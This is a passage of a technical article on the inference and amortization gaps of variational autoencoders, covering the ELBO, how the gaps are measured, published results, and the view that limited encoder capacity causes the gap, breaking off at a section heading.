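# The inference gap of amortized variational encoders: its causes, and whether the analysis carries over to sparse autoencoders

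## Variational autoencoders, shared encoders and the definition of the gap

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network model that learns the probability distribution of a dataset, such as a collection of images, by treating each observation as generated from a few hidden quantities. Its decoder maps hidden quantities to an observation. Its encoder takes an observation and approximates the probability distribution over the hidden quantities that could have produced it, since computing that distribution exactly is infeasible for most models of interest. The same encoder does this for every observation in the dataset.

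The approximation is inexact for two reasons. The distributions that the encoder can return are usually too simple in shape to match the exact distribution, and the encoder often fails to return the best of them. Researchers call the total loss the inference gap and the part due to the second reason the amortization gap. They have offered several explanations for the amortization gap, some of which point to opposite remedies. They are having a similar debate about sparse autoencoders, which are encoder-decoder pairs trained to interpret other neural networks.

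### Latent variables and the intractable posterior

A latent variable model describes how data could arise in two steps. First draw an unobserved quantity z, the latent variable, from a fixed distribution p(z), the prior. Then draw the observation x from a distribution p(x|z) that depends on z. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, give an example for binary data such as black-and-white images. There z is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, the decoder is a neural network that turns z into one probability per pixel, and each pixel then comes out as 1 or 0 with its own probability. Every ingredient is simple. The resulting distribution of x can still be very complicated, because it averages over all possible values of z:

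    p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz

Training means adjusting the decoder's weights so that p(x) is high for the observations in the dataset. Inference is the reverse problem: given x, which values of z are plausible? Bayes' rule gives the answer, a distribution called the posterior:

    p(z|x) = p(x|z) p(z) / p(x)

The numerator requires one pass through the decoder. The denominator is the integral above, which has no closed form because it contains a neural network. Approximating it on a grid is also infeasible. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, worked with image models that have 50 latent dimensions, so even ten grid points per dimension would require 10^50 decoder evaluations per image. Kingma and Welling point out that anyone who could compute p(x) could also compute the posterior, and vice versa.

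The same problem arises without neural networks. The review *Variational Inference* (2016) gives the example of a mixture of Gaussians with unknown means. Each mean enters the likelihood of every datapoint, so the integral does not split into one-dimensional integrals, and the time needed to compute it grows exponentially.

### The evidence lower bound

Variational inference replaces the integral with an optimisation. One picks a family of manageable distributions, the variational family, and looks for the member q closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q || p) = E_q[log q(z) − log p(z)], where E_q is the average over z drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

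Computing this divergence directly would require the posterior, which is the thing nobody has. A short rearrangement gets around that. Since log p(x) does not depend on z, averaging it over q changes nothing:

    log p(x) = E_q[log p(x)]
             = E_q[log p(x,z) − log p(z|x)]
             = E_q[log p(x,z) − log q(z|x)] + E_q[log q(z|x) − log p(z|x)]
             = ELBO + KL(q(z|x) || p(z|x))

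The second line is Bayes' rule, and the third adds and subtracts log q(z|x). The first term is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, often written L[q]. It contains only the joint distribution p(x,z) and q itself, both of which we can evaluate. Because the KL term is never negative, L[q] cannot exceed log p(x). For a fixed decoder, log p(x) does not depend on q, so changing q to raise the ELBO lowers its KL divergence from the posterior by the same amount. We can therefore bring q closer to the posterior without computing the posterior.

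A second way of writing the same quantity explains the word "autoencoder":

    L[q] = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) || p(z))

The first term is high when values of z drawn from q let the decoder reconstruct x. The second is a penalty for moving q away from the prior. Training on this objective uses the "reparameterization trick", which samples z as μ + σε, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation that the encoder outputs and ε is standard Gaussian noise. The randomness is then all in ε, so gradients can pass through μ and σ to the encoder's weights.

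Training changes the decoder along with the encoder. Kingma and Welling present this joint training as having two benefits, since by the identity a higher ELBO means a better model of the data, a better approximation to the posterior, or both. But the objective does not distinguish between them. A change to the decoder can raise the ELBO by raising log p(x) or by moving the posterior towards what the encoder already outputs.

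### One encoder for every datapoint

Traditional variational inference gives each observation its own parameters. If q is a factorised Gaussian (one with independent dimensions, the common choice), these parameters are means and standard deviations, which an optimiser adjusts to raise that observation's ELBO. A VAE instead computes the parameters for every observation x with a single function, the encoder. *A Frequentist Statistical Introduction to Variational Inference, Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models* (2025) describes training as fitting the encoder to predict the mean and standard deviation that would be optimal for any given input.

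An encoder needs only one forward pass per image, which is far less computation than optimizing for each image separately. To find the per-datapoint optimum for VAEs they had already trained, Cremer and colleagues used 100 samples of z for each estimate of the ELBO and tested for convergence once every 100 gradient steps. This took so much computation that they evaluated only 1,000 images from each of two simpler datasets and 100 from a harder one. The difference is even larger during training, because the decoder changes at every step and makes the previous per-image solutions out of date.

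The traditional method also has to store a mean and a standard deviation for each latent dimension of each image. With 50 latent dimensions, that comes to six million numbers for the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The encoder that Cremer and colleagues used for MNIST, with two hidden layers of 200 units, has about 217,000 weights, and it would have as many for a dataset ten times the size. The encoder can also process images from outside the training set, for which the traditional method has to start a new optimisation.

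This arrangement is called amortized inference, by analogy with spreading a cost over many uses. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) used the term for algorithms that do computation in advance so that later queries run fast, and VAE papers usually cite *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014). *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, December 2013) introduced the VAE. *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra, January 2014) presented essentially the same method, developed at the same time. The Helmholtz machine of 1995 had already paired a generative model with a recognition network, but its training procedure did not optimise a single objective.

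In *Amortized Variational Inference*, Margossian and Blei (2023) examine whether sharing one encoder across observations must reduce accuracy. They first prove that a shared encoder, however flexible, is always more restricted than separate parameters for each observation. The proof considers two identical observations. Separate parameters could assign them different distributions, but a function of x must assign them the same one. This restriction does no harm if the same distribution is best for both, so they next ask which models have an "ideal inference function", one that maps every observation to its own optimum.

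Margossian and Blei show that a single function can map each observation to its optimal variational parameters in what they call simple hierarchical models. In these models, each observation has its own latent variable, and the observations are linked only through parameters common to all. The generative model of a VAE is one example. In a linear example that they solve exactly, the optimal mean is a straight-line function of x and the optimal variance is constant, so an encoder with three parameters (slope, intercept and variance) removes the loss from amortization entirely for a dataset of any size. No such function exists for hidden Markov models, where each latent variable depends on the previous one.

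For VAEs, a function with no amortization gap exists in principle, so sharing an encoder does not make the gap unavoidable. An explanation of the gap therefore has to account for why trained encoders do not learn such a function.

### The three gaps

The standard vocabulary comes from Cremer and colleagues. Fix the decoder and take one observation x. Let q be the distribution that the encoder returns and q* the best member of the variational family for that x, meaning the one with the highest ELBO. Then

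    log p(x) − L[q]  =  (log p(x) − L[q*])  +  (L[q*] − L[q])
     inference gap   =   approximation gap  +  amortization gap

By the identity derived above, the inference gap equals KL(q(z|x) || p(z|x)), and the approximation gap equals the same divergence with q* in place of q. The amortization gap is the inference gap minus the approximation gap. None of the three gaps can be negative. The approximation gap is zero only if the family contains the posterior, and the amortization gap is zero only if the encoder's output is as good as q*, the optimum for that datapoint.

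The inference gap is the whole loss from approximate inference, and the amortization gap is the part due to the shared encoder. The terms are easy to mix up because the encoder is also called the inference network. A VAE with a perfect encoder could still have a large inference gap if its variational family were Gaussian and its true posteriors were far from Gaussian.

The term "amortization gap" is a second source of confusion because it is used in two senses. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (Rohleff and Schropp, 2026), which analyses VAEs for statistical models of drug response, splits the total gap into three parts. It reserves "amortization gap" for the loss that would remain with the best possible encoder weights, and calls the loss from not having found those weights the "optimization gap". Cremer and colleagues include both in the amortization gap. *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization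 for Amortized Variational Inference* (Pollastro, Apicella and colleagues, 2026) keeps this wider sense, which is easier to measure because it compares the trained encoder with an optimum for each datapoint and doesn't require finding the best weights of a neural network. The wider sense also leaves the cause of the gap open, whereas a definition based only on the limits of what the encoder can express presupposes that a weak encoder is to blame.

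*A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) recommends richer variational families to reduce the approximation gap and better optimisation for each datapoint to reduce the amortization gap. A common way to optimise for each datapoint is to start from the encoder's output and refine it with further optimisation steps. Pollastro and colleagues note that this brings back some of the computation the encoder was meant to avoid.

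A model can have a small inference gap and still be poor. If the decoder ignores z, the posterior equals the prior for every x, so an encoder that always returns the prior has a gap of zero. The latent variables then carry no information about the data, a failure known as posterior collapse.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the true posterior for some observation is a two-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1 in each coordinate and a correlation of 0.8. Its contours are long ellipses along the diagonal. The encoder can return only factorised Gaussians, whose contours are circles or ellipses aligned with the axes.

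Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, work out this situation in general. Write Σ for the covariance matrix of the posterior, Ψ for the diagonal covariance matrix of q, δ for the error in the mean of q, and n for the number of dimensions. The divergence is

    KL(q || p) = ½ [trace(ΨΣ⁻¹) − log|ΨΣ⁻¹| − n] + ½ δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

The last term is smallest at δ = 0, so the best factorised Gaussian has the right mean. Minimising the rest makes each variance equal to one over the corresponding diagonal entry of Σ⁻¹. The determinant of Σ is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 and both diagonal entries of Σ⁻¹ are 1/0.36, so the best variances are 0.36. This is the variance of one coordinate when the other is known, and it is much smaller than the coordinate's true variance of 1. The trace term cancels against n, which leaves an approximation gap of −½ ln(0.36) = 0.511 nats.

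If the encoder returns the right variances but a mean that is off by 0.3 in one coordinate, the amortization gap is ½ × 0.09/0.36 = 0.125 nats. The inference gap is then 0.511 + 0.125 = 0.636 nats. The probability implied by the ELBO for this observation is therefore e^−0.636, or about 0.53, times the true value.

Other mistakes by the encoder have quite different prices:

| Encoder's output | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Inference gap |
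|---|---|---|---|
| Best factorised Gaussian | 0.511 | 0 | 0.511 |
| Mean off by 0.3 in one coordinate | 0.511 | 0.125 | 0.636 |
| Mean off by 0.3 in both, same direction | 0.511 | 0.050 | 0.561 |
| Mean off by 0.3 in both, opposite directions | 0.511 | 0.450 | 0.961 |
| Right mean, variances of 1 | 0.511 | 0.756 | 1.267 |

An error along the ridge of the posterior adds little to the divergence, while an error of the same length across the ridge adds nine times as much. The divergence in the bottom row is high even though variances of 1 are the true variances of the two coordinates. This is because the divergence averages over q, so it increases sharply when q places probability where the posterior has almost none. A round distribution with unit variances does this on both sides of the ridge.

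The two gaps in this example have different remedies. If the family allowed correlated Gaussians, and the encoder returned the correct covariance with the same error of 0.3 in one coordinate, the approximation gap would disappear and the 0.125 nats would remain. Optimising q for this one observation within the factorised family would remove the 0.125 nats and leave the approximation gap. If the correlation were 0.95 instead of 0.8, the same error in the mean would produce an amortization gap of 0.46 nats. The amortization gap therefore depends on the encoder's accuracy and on the shape of the posterior, which the decoder and the prior determine.

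### Candidate causes

Four explanations for a poor encoder output recur in the literature. The encoder may have too little capacity to represent the map from x to q*, or may not receive all the data on which the posterior depends, a problem that *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (2021) examines in sequence models. Training may update the encoder too slowly for a decoder that keeps changing, so that the encoder has to fit what Rohleff and Schropp call a moving target. The encoder may overfit, approximating the posterior well on training data but badly on new data. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that extra capacity could make this worse. Finally, the decoder may adapt to the encoder during training, so that its posteriors take a shape the encoder's distributions can match. This changes the size of the gaps that the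 other explanations are meant to account for.

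## How the gap is measured and how large it was found to be

Splitting the inference gap requires three quantities for each image: log p(x), L[q*] and L[q]. The decoder stays fixed throughout, so each image's true posterior does too. L[q] is the easiest to estimate. Cremer and colleagues ran the encoder and averaged over 5,000 samples from the distribution it returned to estimate the ELBO. L[q*] requires a separate optimisation for each image. Log p(x) is the hardest, because it is the integral that variational inference is designed to avoid computing. They estimated it in two ways that both tend to give values that are too low, and kept the larger result. The two gaps are then log p(x) − L[q*] and L[q*] − L[q].

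### Two estimates of log p(x)

Importance weighting starts from an identity that holds for any q that covers the posterior:

    p(x) = E_q[ p(x,z) / q(z|x) ]

The ratio is the importance weight of a sample. It corrects for drawing z from q instead of from the prior. The average weight of k samples is an unbiased estimate of p(x), and its logarithm gives the bound that Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, introduced as a training objective:

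    L_k = E[ log (1/k) Σ p(x,z_i) / q(z_i|x) ],   with z_1, …, z_k drawn from q

With k = 1, this bound is the ELBO. Burda and colleagues proved that the bound never falls as k grows, and that it approaches log p(x) if the weights have a finite upper limit.

The gain comes from averaging the weights before taking the logarithm. Suppose 20% of the samples from q land where the posterior has nearly all its probability, with a weight of 5p(x) each, and the other 80% have a weight of e^−20 p(x). The ELBO averages the logarithms of the weights, so the low-weight samples pull it down to 15.7 nats below log p(x). With 100 samples, the average weight is close to p(x), and the bound is only about 0.02 nats below log p(x).

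The estimate can come out too low, without any warning, when q puts so little probability on an important region that all 5,000 samples miss it. Wu, Burda and colleagues measured this error in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* (2016). On binarised MNIST, where each pixel is 0 or 1, the importance-weighted bound was at least 1 nat too low. On MNIST with continuous grey levels, it was at least 33.2 nats too low for training images and 187.4 nats too low for test images. The samples came from the encoder, so a poor encoder lowered both the estimate of log p(x) and the ELBO, which hid part of the gap the encoder had caused. According to their slides, Cremer and colleagues drew the samples from q* instead, which makes this bound also independent of the encoder.

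Their other estimator was annealed importance sampling (AIS). Neal, in *Annealed Importance Sampling*, replaced the single jump from an easy distribution to the target with a long series of small ones. For a VAE the series is

    f_t(z) = p(z) p(x|z)^β_t,   with β_t rising from 0 to 1

At β = 0 this is the prior, and at β = 1 it is p(x,z), which is proportional to the posterior. A run starts by drawing z from the prior and setting the weight to 1. Each step raises β slightly, multiplies the weight by p(x|z) to the power of that increase, and then moves z with a Markov chain update that leaves the new intermediate distribution unchanged. When β reaches 1, the weight is an unbiased estimate of p(x). With 10,000 equal steps, a sample with log p(x|z) = −500 changes the weight by a factor of only e^−0.05, or about 0.95, in one step. The updates also move z gradually towards regions of high posterior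 probability, which plain sampling from the prior would reach only by chance.

Cremer and colleagues ran 100 such chains per image, each with 10,000 intermediate distributions. Each update took ten steps of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a gradient-based sampling method, so one image required roughly ten million gradient evaluations through the decoder. Wu and colleagues had found that starting the chains from the encoder's output gave about the same accuracy with a tenth of the intermediate distributions. Cremer and colleagues still started from the prior so that their estimate would not depend on the encoder.

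### Checking the estimates with bidirectional Monte Carlo

Taking the logarithm of an unbiased estimate of p(x) gives a biased estimate of log p(x). Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, call this a stochastic lower bound. Its average is at most log p(x), and the probability that it exceeds log p(x) by more than b nats is below e^−b. The probability of overestimating by more than 5 nats is therefore less than 0.7%, so it is sensible to keep the larger of two estimates. The bound doesn't show how far it is below the true value.

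Checking how close a lower bound is to log p(x) requires an upper bound, which is harder to get. A good lower bound only requires finding regions where the posterior has a lot of probability, while a good upper bound requires establishing that there is no more of it anywhere else. Grosse and colleagues get an upper bound by running AIS backwards, from the posterior to the prior. This gives an unbiased estimate of 1/p(x), whose negative logarithm tends to overestimate log p(x). If the forward and backward results agree to within a nat, log p(x) is very unlikely to be more than a few nats from either.

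The backward run has to start from an exact posterior sample. No one has such a sample for a real image, but simulating an image from the model provides one. The simulation draws z from the prior, passes it through the decoder and draws an image x from the resulting distribution. The pair (z, x) has the same joint distribution as if x had been drawn first and z had then been drawn from the posterior given x, so z is an exact posterior sample for x.

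With this check, Cremer and colleagues found that the two bounds differed by at most 0.1 nat on 1,000 simulated images for each of the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) models. For a simplified version of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they differed by at most 1 nat on 100 simulated images. Cremer and colleagues could not validate the estimates for the original CIFAR-10 in a reasonable time, so they set each colour channel of each pixel to 0 or 1 and modelled the resulting 3,072 binary values per image.

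The check gives no rigorous guarantee for real images, whose posteriors may be harder to sample than those of images the model generates. Grosse and colleagues offer it as a rough indication. Wu and colleagues cite later work by Grosse and others in which AIS behaved much the same on real and simulated data. Extrapolating from simulated to real images is therefore reasonable when the model fits its data fairly well, and less so otherwise.

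### Finding the best approximation for each image

To estimate L[q*], Cremer and colleagues discarded the encoder's output, started each image's mean and variance at those of the prior, and optimised them using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001. They stopped when ten consecutive 100-step averages of the ELBO had failed to beat the best average so far.

Starting from the prior keeps the search independent of the encoder, but it doesn't guarantee the global optimum. Cremer and colleagues trained a small VAE with two latent dimensions so that they could plot the posteriors, and one image's posterior had two separate peaks. A Gaussian fits one peak or the other, and which one the optimiser reaches can depend on where it starts. The same plots show how much the loss varies between images, which can't be seen from an average. One posterior was close to a factorised Gaussian, another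 was strongly correlated across dimensions, and for a third the encoder's distribution barely overlapped with the true posterior.

### The sizes Cremer and colleagues found

The gaps were measured on training images, for models with a factorised Gaussian q and for models with a more flexible family, the "auxiliary flow". A flow passes Gaussian noise through a series of invertible neural-network transformations, which can give its distribution a complicated shape. The auxiliary version adds random variables to q, which make it more flexible still. All figures except the image counts and shares are in nats.

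| Dataset and family | Images | log p(x), estimated | L[q*] | L[q] | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Amortization share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Gaussian | 1,000 | −89.80 | −91.23 | −92.57 | 1.43 | 1.34 | 48% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Gaussian | 1,000 | −97.47 | −100.53 | −104.75 | 3.06 | 4.22 | 58% |
| Binarised CIFAR, Gaussian | 100 | −816.90 | −831.65 | −869.12 | 14.75 | 37.47 | 72% |
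| MNIST, flow | 1,000 | −88.94 | −90.38 | −91.79 | 1.44 | 1.41 | 49% |
| Fashion-MNIST, flow | 1,000 | −97.41 | −99.10 | −103.76 | 1.69 | 4.66 | 73% |
| Binarised CIFAR, flow | 100 | −820.56 | −822.16 | −864.28 | 1.60 | 42.12 | 96% |

For the Gaussian models, the two gaps are about equal on MNIST, but the amortization gap is more than twice the approximation gap on CIFAR. The amortization gap is larger on CIFAR partly because the images are larger. A binarised CIFAR image has 3,072 values, compared with 784 for an MNIST or Fashion-MNIST image. Per value, the amortization gap is 0.0017 nats on MNIST, 0.0054 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.0122 on CIFAR, so it still grows with the difficulty of the dataset.

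A difference of a nat or two matters on this benchmark, even next to a log-likelihood of −90. Wu and colleagues noted that 1 nat on binarised MNIST was about half the difference between the best model of the time that ignored the arrangement of pixels and one that used it.

As expected, the flow models have much smaller approximation gaps on the two harder datasets, though their amortization gaps are slightly larger. On MNIST the flow did not reduce the approximation gap. One likely reason is that the auxiliary variables loosen the bound by an additional divergence term, which the subtraction leaves in the approximation gap. On CIFAR the inference gap fell by 8.5 nats, but the ELBO rose by only 4.8 because the estimated log p(x) was 3.7 nats lower. Differences in gaps between two separately trained models therefore also reflect differences between their decoders.

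The sizes of the gaps also depend on the training schedule. The models in the table had a warm-up phase in which the objective gave reduced weight to the entropy of q, a measure of its spread. Without the warm-up, the Gaussian models had approximation and amortization gaps of 1.02 and 1.49 nats on MNIST, and 1.29 and 3.05 nats on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, the amortization gap was therefore the larger of the two without warm-up but the smaller with it. On Fashion-MNIST, removing the warm-up shrank the whole inference gap from 7.28 to 4.34 nats but made the model worse, lowering its estimated log p(x) by about 5 nats.

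These networks were small even for 2018; the CIFAR encoder had three convolutional layers. Cremer and colleagues tried larger encoders on two datasets, and these reduced the amortization gap on both. The gap was larger on held-out images than on training images.

### What can bias the split

Two possible errors in the procedure bias the split between the approximation and amortization gaps in opposite directions. If the estimate of log p(x) is too low, the measured approximation gap is too small by the same amount. The amortization gap doesn't depend on log p(x), so it is unaffected and looks like a larger share of the total than it is. If the per-image optimiser stops short of q*, the measured L[q*] is too low, which makes the amortization gap too small and the approximation gap too large by the same amount. The total is unchanged, so amortization looks less important than it is. This shortfall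 is different from Rohleff and Schropp's optimization gap, which concerns the encoder's weights.

In the worked example of the previous section, the true approximation gap was 0.511 nats and the true amortization gap was 0.125 nats. If the estimate of log p(x) were 0.1 nats too low and the optimiser stopped 0.05 nats short, the measured gaps would be 0.461 and 0.075 nats. The measured inference gap would be 0.1 nats too small, and amortization would appear to account for 14% of it instead of 20%.

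For the Gaussian models, the amortization gap exceeds the approximation gap by 22.7 nats on CIFAR and 1.16 nats on Fashion-MNIST. To overturn these rankings, the estimates of log p(x) would have to be too low by at least those amounts, but the corresponding discrepancies on simulated images were at most 1 nat and 0.1 nats. An optimiser that stopped early would only have made both margins look smaller than they are. The ranking on these two datasets is therefore solid for these models, unless AIS works far worse on real images than on simulated ones. On MNIST, the approximation gap is larger by only 0.09 nats, and an average optimiser shortfall of 0.05 nats would be enough to reverse the ranking, so the two gaps can only be described as about equal.

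Sampling error is also a concern, mainly for CIFAR with its 100 images, and the published table has no error bars. But each gap is the difference between two bounds on the same images, so differences in likelihood between images mostly cancel out. The exact figure of 37.47 is less reliable than the conclusion that amortization accounts for most of the loss.

### Later measurements

Few such measurements exist for larger or hierarchical VAEs, and later work still relies heavily on the figures from 2018. *The Diffusion Encoder* (2026), which replaces the Gaussian encoder with a more expressive one, cites earlier studies for the claim that the amortization gap is often the dominant part of the inference gap.

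One reason for the scarcity is the amount of computation required. A hierarchical VAE has many layers of latent variables, each depending on the layers before it. Penninga and van Sloun (2026), in *Iterative Amortized Hierarchical VAE*, point out that the computation needed to refine the latent variables for each input grows with the square of the number of layers. They made refinement practical by building a decoder whose layers contribute separate spatial frequencies, so updating one layer does not require running all the later ones.

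Their experiment comes closest to a measurement on a deep model. They trained one model with 30 latent layers on CIFAR-10 and one with 40 on fastMRI, a set of magnetic resonance images. With the weights fixed, they compared a single encoder pass with the same pass followed by 50 refinement steps per layer. Refinement reduced the mean squared reconstruction error from 18.27 to 17.84 on CIFAR-10 (about 2%) and from 161.2 to 145.0 on fastMRI (about 10%). It also increased inference time from 0.05 to 0.24 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 0.08 to 0.29 seconds on fastMRI.

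So the encoder's output could be improved in deep models too, but these numbers can't be converted into an amortization gap in nats. The refinement searches for a single probable value of the latent variables, whereas L[q*] requires the best distribution over them. A lower reconstruction error can also come with a less probable latent value, which the ELBO would penalize. The likelihood figures that Penninga and van Sloun report don't give the gap either, since they appear to be likelihoods of the latent values under the prior, not of the images under the model.

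Pollastro and colleagues ran a cleaner test on a much smaller problem. They generated 5,000 datapoints with two latent and three observed dimensions from a known formula, and used that formula as a fixed decoder. An ordinary encoder with two hidden units reached an ELBO of −7.83. They then added a second network that adjusts the encoder's weights for each input, which raised the ELBO to −6.36. Both encoders return Gaussians and share the same decoder, so L[q*] is at least −6.36 on average and the ordinary encoder had an amortization gap of at least 1.47 nats. When they repeated the experiment with ten differently initialised encoders, the average improvement ranged from 1.41 to 2.15 nats. Their method does not compute L[q*], so the improved encoder's remaining gap is unknown.

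They also report higher ELBOs on held-out images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters. In those experiments they kept training the decoder along with the new encoder, so the gains may come from better inference, a better decoder or both, and don't measure the amortization gap.

In VAE-based image compression, the ELBO approximates the trade-off between file size and distortion, so the amortization gap worsens that trade-off. *Improving Inference for Neural Image Compression* (2020) treats the gap as one of three sources of loss and recommends refining the encoder's output for each image at compression time, when the extra computation happens only once per file.

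Outside VAEs, *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) derives how the gap scales for latent neural processes, which infer a function from a set of n example points. If the encoder summarises the points by a plain average, the variance part of the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Including products of the inputs in the summary gives the encoder information that the plain average discards, and the gap then shrinks as fast as 1/n². Fits to measured gaps gave exponents of −0.81 and −1.75, so the gaps shrank somewhat more slowly than the theory predicts.

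## The view that the encoder has too little capacity or information

The most direct explanation of the amortization gap is that the encoder is too weak. Each image has its own best mean and variance, and to have no gap, the encoder must produce all of them with one function. If that function is complicated, a network of limited size can only approximate it. *A Frequentist Statistical Introduction to Variational Inference, Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models* includes this cause in its definition, describing the gap as the loss due to the shared function's "limited expressivity".

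A large encoder can fail too, if its input leaves out data on which the posterior depends. Adding units doesn't help in that case.

### Why the function can be hard to represent

A simple decoder can require a complicated encoder. Pollastro and colleagues used a fixed decoder that turns two latent variables into three observed values, z₁, z₂ and z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each. If the third value is higher by a small amount r than the first two would predict, the best response near z = (0, 0) is to raise both latent estimates by about r/3. Near (1, 1), the best increase is about 2r/9. Near (−1, −1), the estimates should stay the same, because small changes in z have almost no effect on the third value there. A linear encoder would have to apply the same correction everywhere. The best variances also differ, and are about 0.005, 0.002 and 0.010 at the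 three points, respectively.

Pollastro and colleagues tried ordinary encoders of several widths on this problem. Going from 2 hidden units (20 parameters) to 8 (68 parameters) raised the ELBO from −7.83 to −6.84, and it took about 14 units (116 parameters) to reach roughly −6.4. Because the decoder was fixed, the whole gain of about 1.4 nats came from a smaller amortization gap. Their own design, with input-dependent encoder weights, reached the same ELBO with 68 parameters, so the arrangement of the parameters matters as well as their number.

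Pareek and Risteski (2021), in *The Effects of Invertibility on the Representational Complexity of Encoders*, proved the strongest version of the capacity view. Under standard assumptions in computational complexity, some decoders need an encoder exponentially larger than themselves. The proof relies on functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, like those used in cryptography. If a decoder uses such a function to map a string of bits z to x, the posterior given x is concentrated on the one string that produces it. An accurate encoder would have to recover z from x, which no small network can do if the function is hard to invert. For decoders that are "strongly invertible", as the paper formally defines it, the encoder need not be much more complex than the decoder.

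This is a worst case, and there is no reason to think that a decoder trained on pictures of clothing resembles a cipher. Optimising separately for each datapoint would also fail in any reasonable time in the worst case, because it would require solving the same unscrambling problem. The theorem is therefore more about the difficulty of inference in general than about the accuracy lost by sharing one encoder.

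### Wider encoders

Cremer and colleagues tested the capacity view by retraining their MNIST and Fashion-MNIST models with 500 units instead of 200 in each of the encoder's two hidden layers. This roughly tripled the number of encoder weights, from about 217,000 to 693,000. The gaps below are in nats.

| Dataset and family | Amortization gap, 200 units | Amortization gap, 500 units | Approximation gap, 200 units | Approximation gap, 500 units |
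|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Gaussian | 1.34 | 1.11 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Gaussian | 4.22 | 3.09 | 3.06 | 3.65 |
| MNIST, auxiliary flow | 1.41 | 0.75 | 1.44 | 1.45 |
| Fashion-MNIST, auxiliary flow | 4.66 | 3.76 | 1.69 | 1.73 |

The amortization gap fell in all four cases. For the Gaussian models it fell by 17% on MNIST and 27% on Fashion-MNIST.

It's less clear how much of this is due to capacity alone, because the decoders were retrained too and the true posteriors changed with them. On Fashion-MNIST, the Gaussian model's ELBO rose by 2.02 nats, of which 1.48 came from a higher estimated log p(x) and 0.54 from a smaller inference gap. The amortization gap shrank by more than that, but the approximation gap grew and offset part of the gain. The better encoder seems to have let training find a better decoder, whose posteriors were somewhat harder for a Gaussian to match.

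### Linear encoders and normalizing flows

A second experiment by Cremer and colleagues avoids this problem. They trained a VAE on MNIST, discarded its encoder and trained new encoders on the frozen decoder, which kept the true posteriors the same. To make the amortization gap large, they gave the new encoders no hidden layers, so each output was a weighted sum of the pixels. With a factorised Gaussian, the amortization gap was 43.22 nats and the approximation gap only 1.91. Sparse autoencoders usually have an encoder almost this simple, and *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) gives this as a reason to expect an amortization gap in them too.

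Cremer and colleagues then replaced the Gaussian with a flow, known in full as a normalizing flow, and kept the linear encoder. If z₀ is the Gaussian sample that enters the flow and z_T is what comes out of its invertible functions, the density of z_T follows from the change-of-variables formula:

    q_T(z_T) = q_0(z_0) / |det ∂z_T/∂z_0|

The determinant measures how much the functions stretch the space around z₀. Where they stretch it, the same probability covers a larger volume and the density falls. For this to be practical, the functions must be flexible but have a determinant that is cheap to compute. The flow in this experiment splits the vector into two parts, a and b, and uses each part to rescale and shift the other:

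    a' = a · σ₁(b) + μ₁(b)
    b' = b · σ₂(a') + μ₂(a')

Here σ₁, σ₂, μ₁ and μ₂ are neural networks. They don't need to be invertible, because given a' and b', one can compute σ₂(a') and μ₂(a'), solve for b, and then solve for a in the same way. The determinant is the product of all the scale factors. If a and b are independent Gaussian numbers, even the simple choice σ₁ = 1 and μ₁(b) = b² makes the first line bend a round cloud of samples into a crescent, which no Gaussian can match.

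The usual reason for adding a flow is to get such shapes and thereby reduce the approximation gap. On the frozen decoder, where the estimated log p(x) was −84.70, the flow mostly did something else:

| Family, with a linear encoder | L[q*] | L[q] | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised Gaussian | −86.61 | −129.83 | 1.91 | 43.22 |
| Auxiliary flow | −85.48 | −98.58 | 0.78 | 13.10 |
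| Flow | −85.13 | −97.99 | 0.43 | 12.86 |

The plain flow raised the ELBO by 31.8 nats. Of this gain, 30.4 nats came from a smaller amortization gap and 1.5 from a smaller approximation gap.

The flow's networks work as extra layers of the encoder. The linear encoder places z₀ near a mean μ(x), and the flow then moves it to near T(μ(x)), where T is the flow's whole series of functions. Because T is nonlinear, the final position is a nonlinear function of the image even though μ(x) is linear. If z₀ had almost no variance, the flow would have hardly any shape to change, but it could still move the distribution to a better place. Cremer and colleagues point out that these transformations have the same structure as reversible residual networks, which can represent functions about as complex as ordinary networks can.

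A flow can't restore information that the encoder has already lost, though. If the linear step gives two different images the same mean and variance, their distributions will also be the same after the flow. This may partly explain why about 13 nats remained.

Given this result, when a paper reports a better ELBO after replacing a Gaussian with a richer family, the gain could come from better-shaped distributions or from a stronger encoder, and one has to estimate L[q*] to tell which. The same applies to *The Diffusion Encoder*, which argues for a more expressive encoder partly with a toy model in which a Gaussian does not fit the true posterior at any value of x. But the experiment used a linear encoder, which is an extreme case. With full-sized encoders, adding the auxiliary flow did not consistently reduce the amortization gap. With 500 hidden units, the gap was smaller with the flow than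 with the Gaussian on MNIST (0.75 against 1.11 nats) but larger on Fashion-MNIST (3.76 against 3.09).

### When one function is enough

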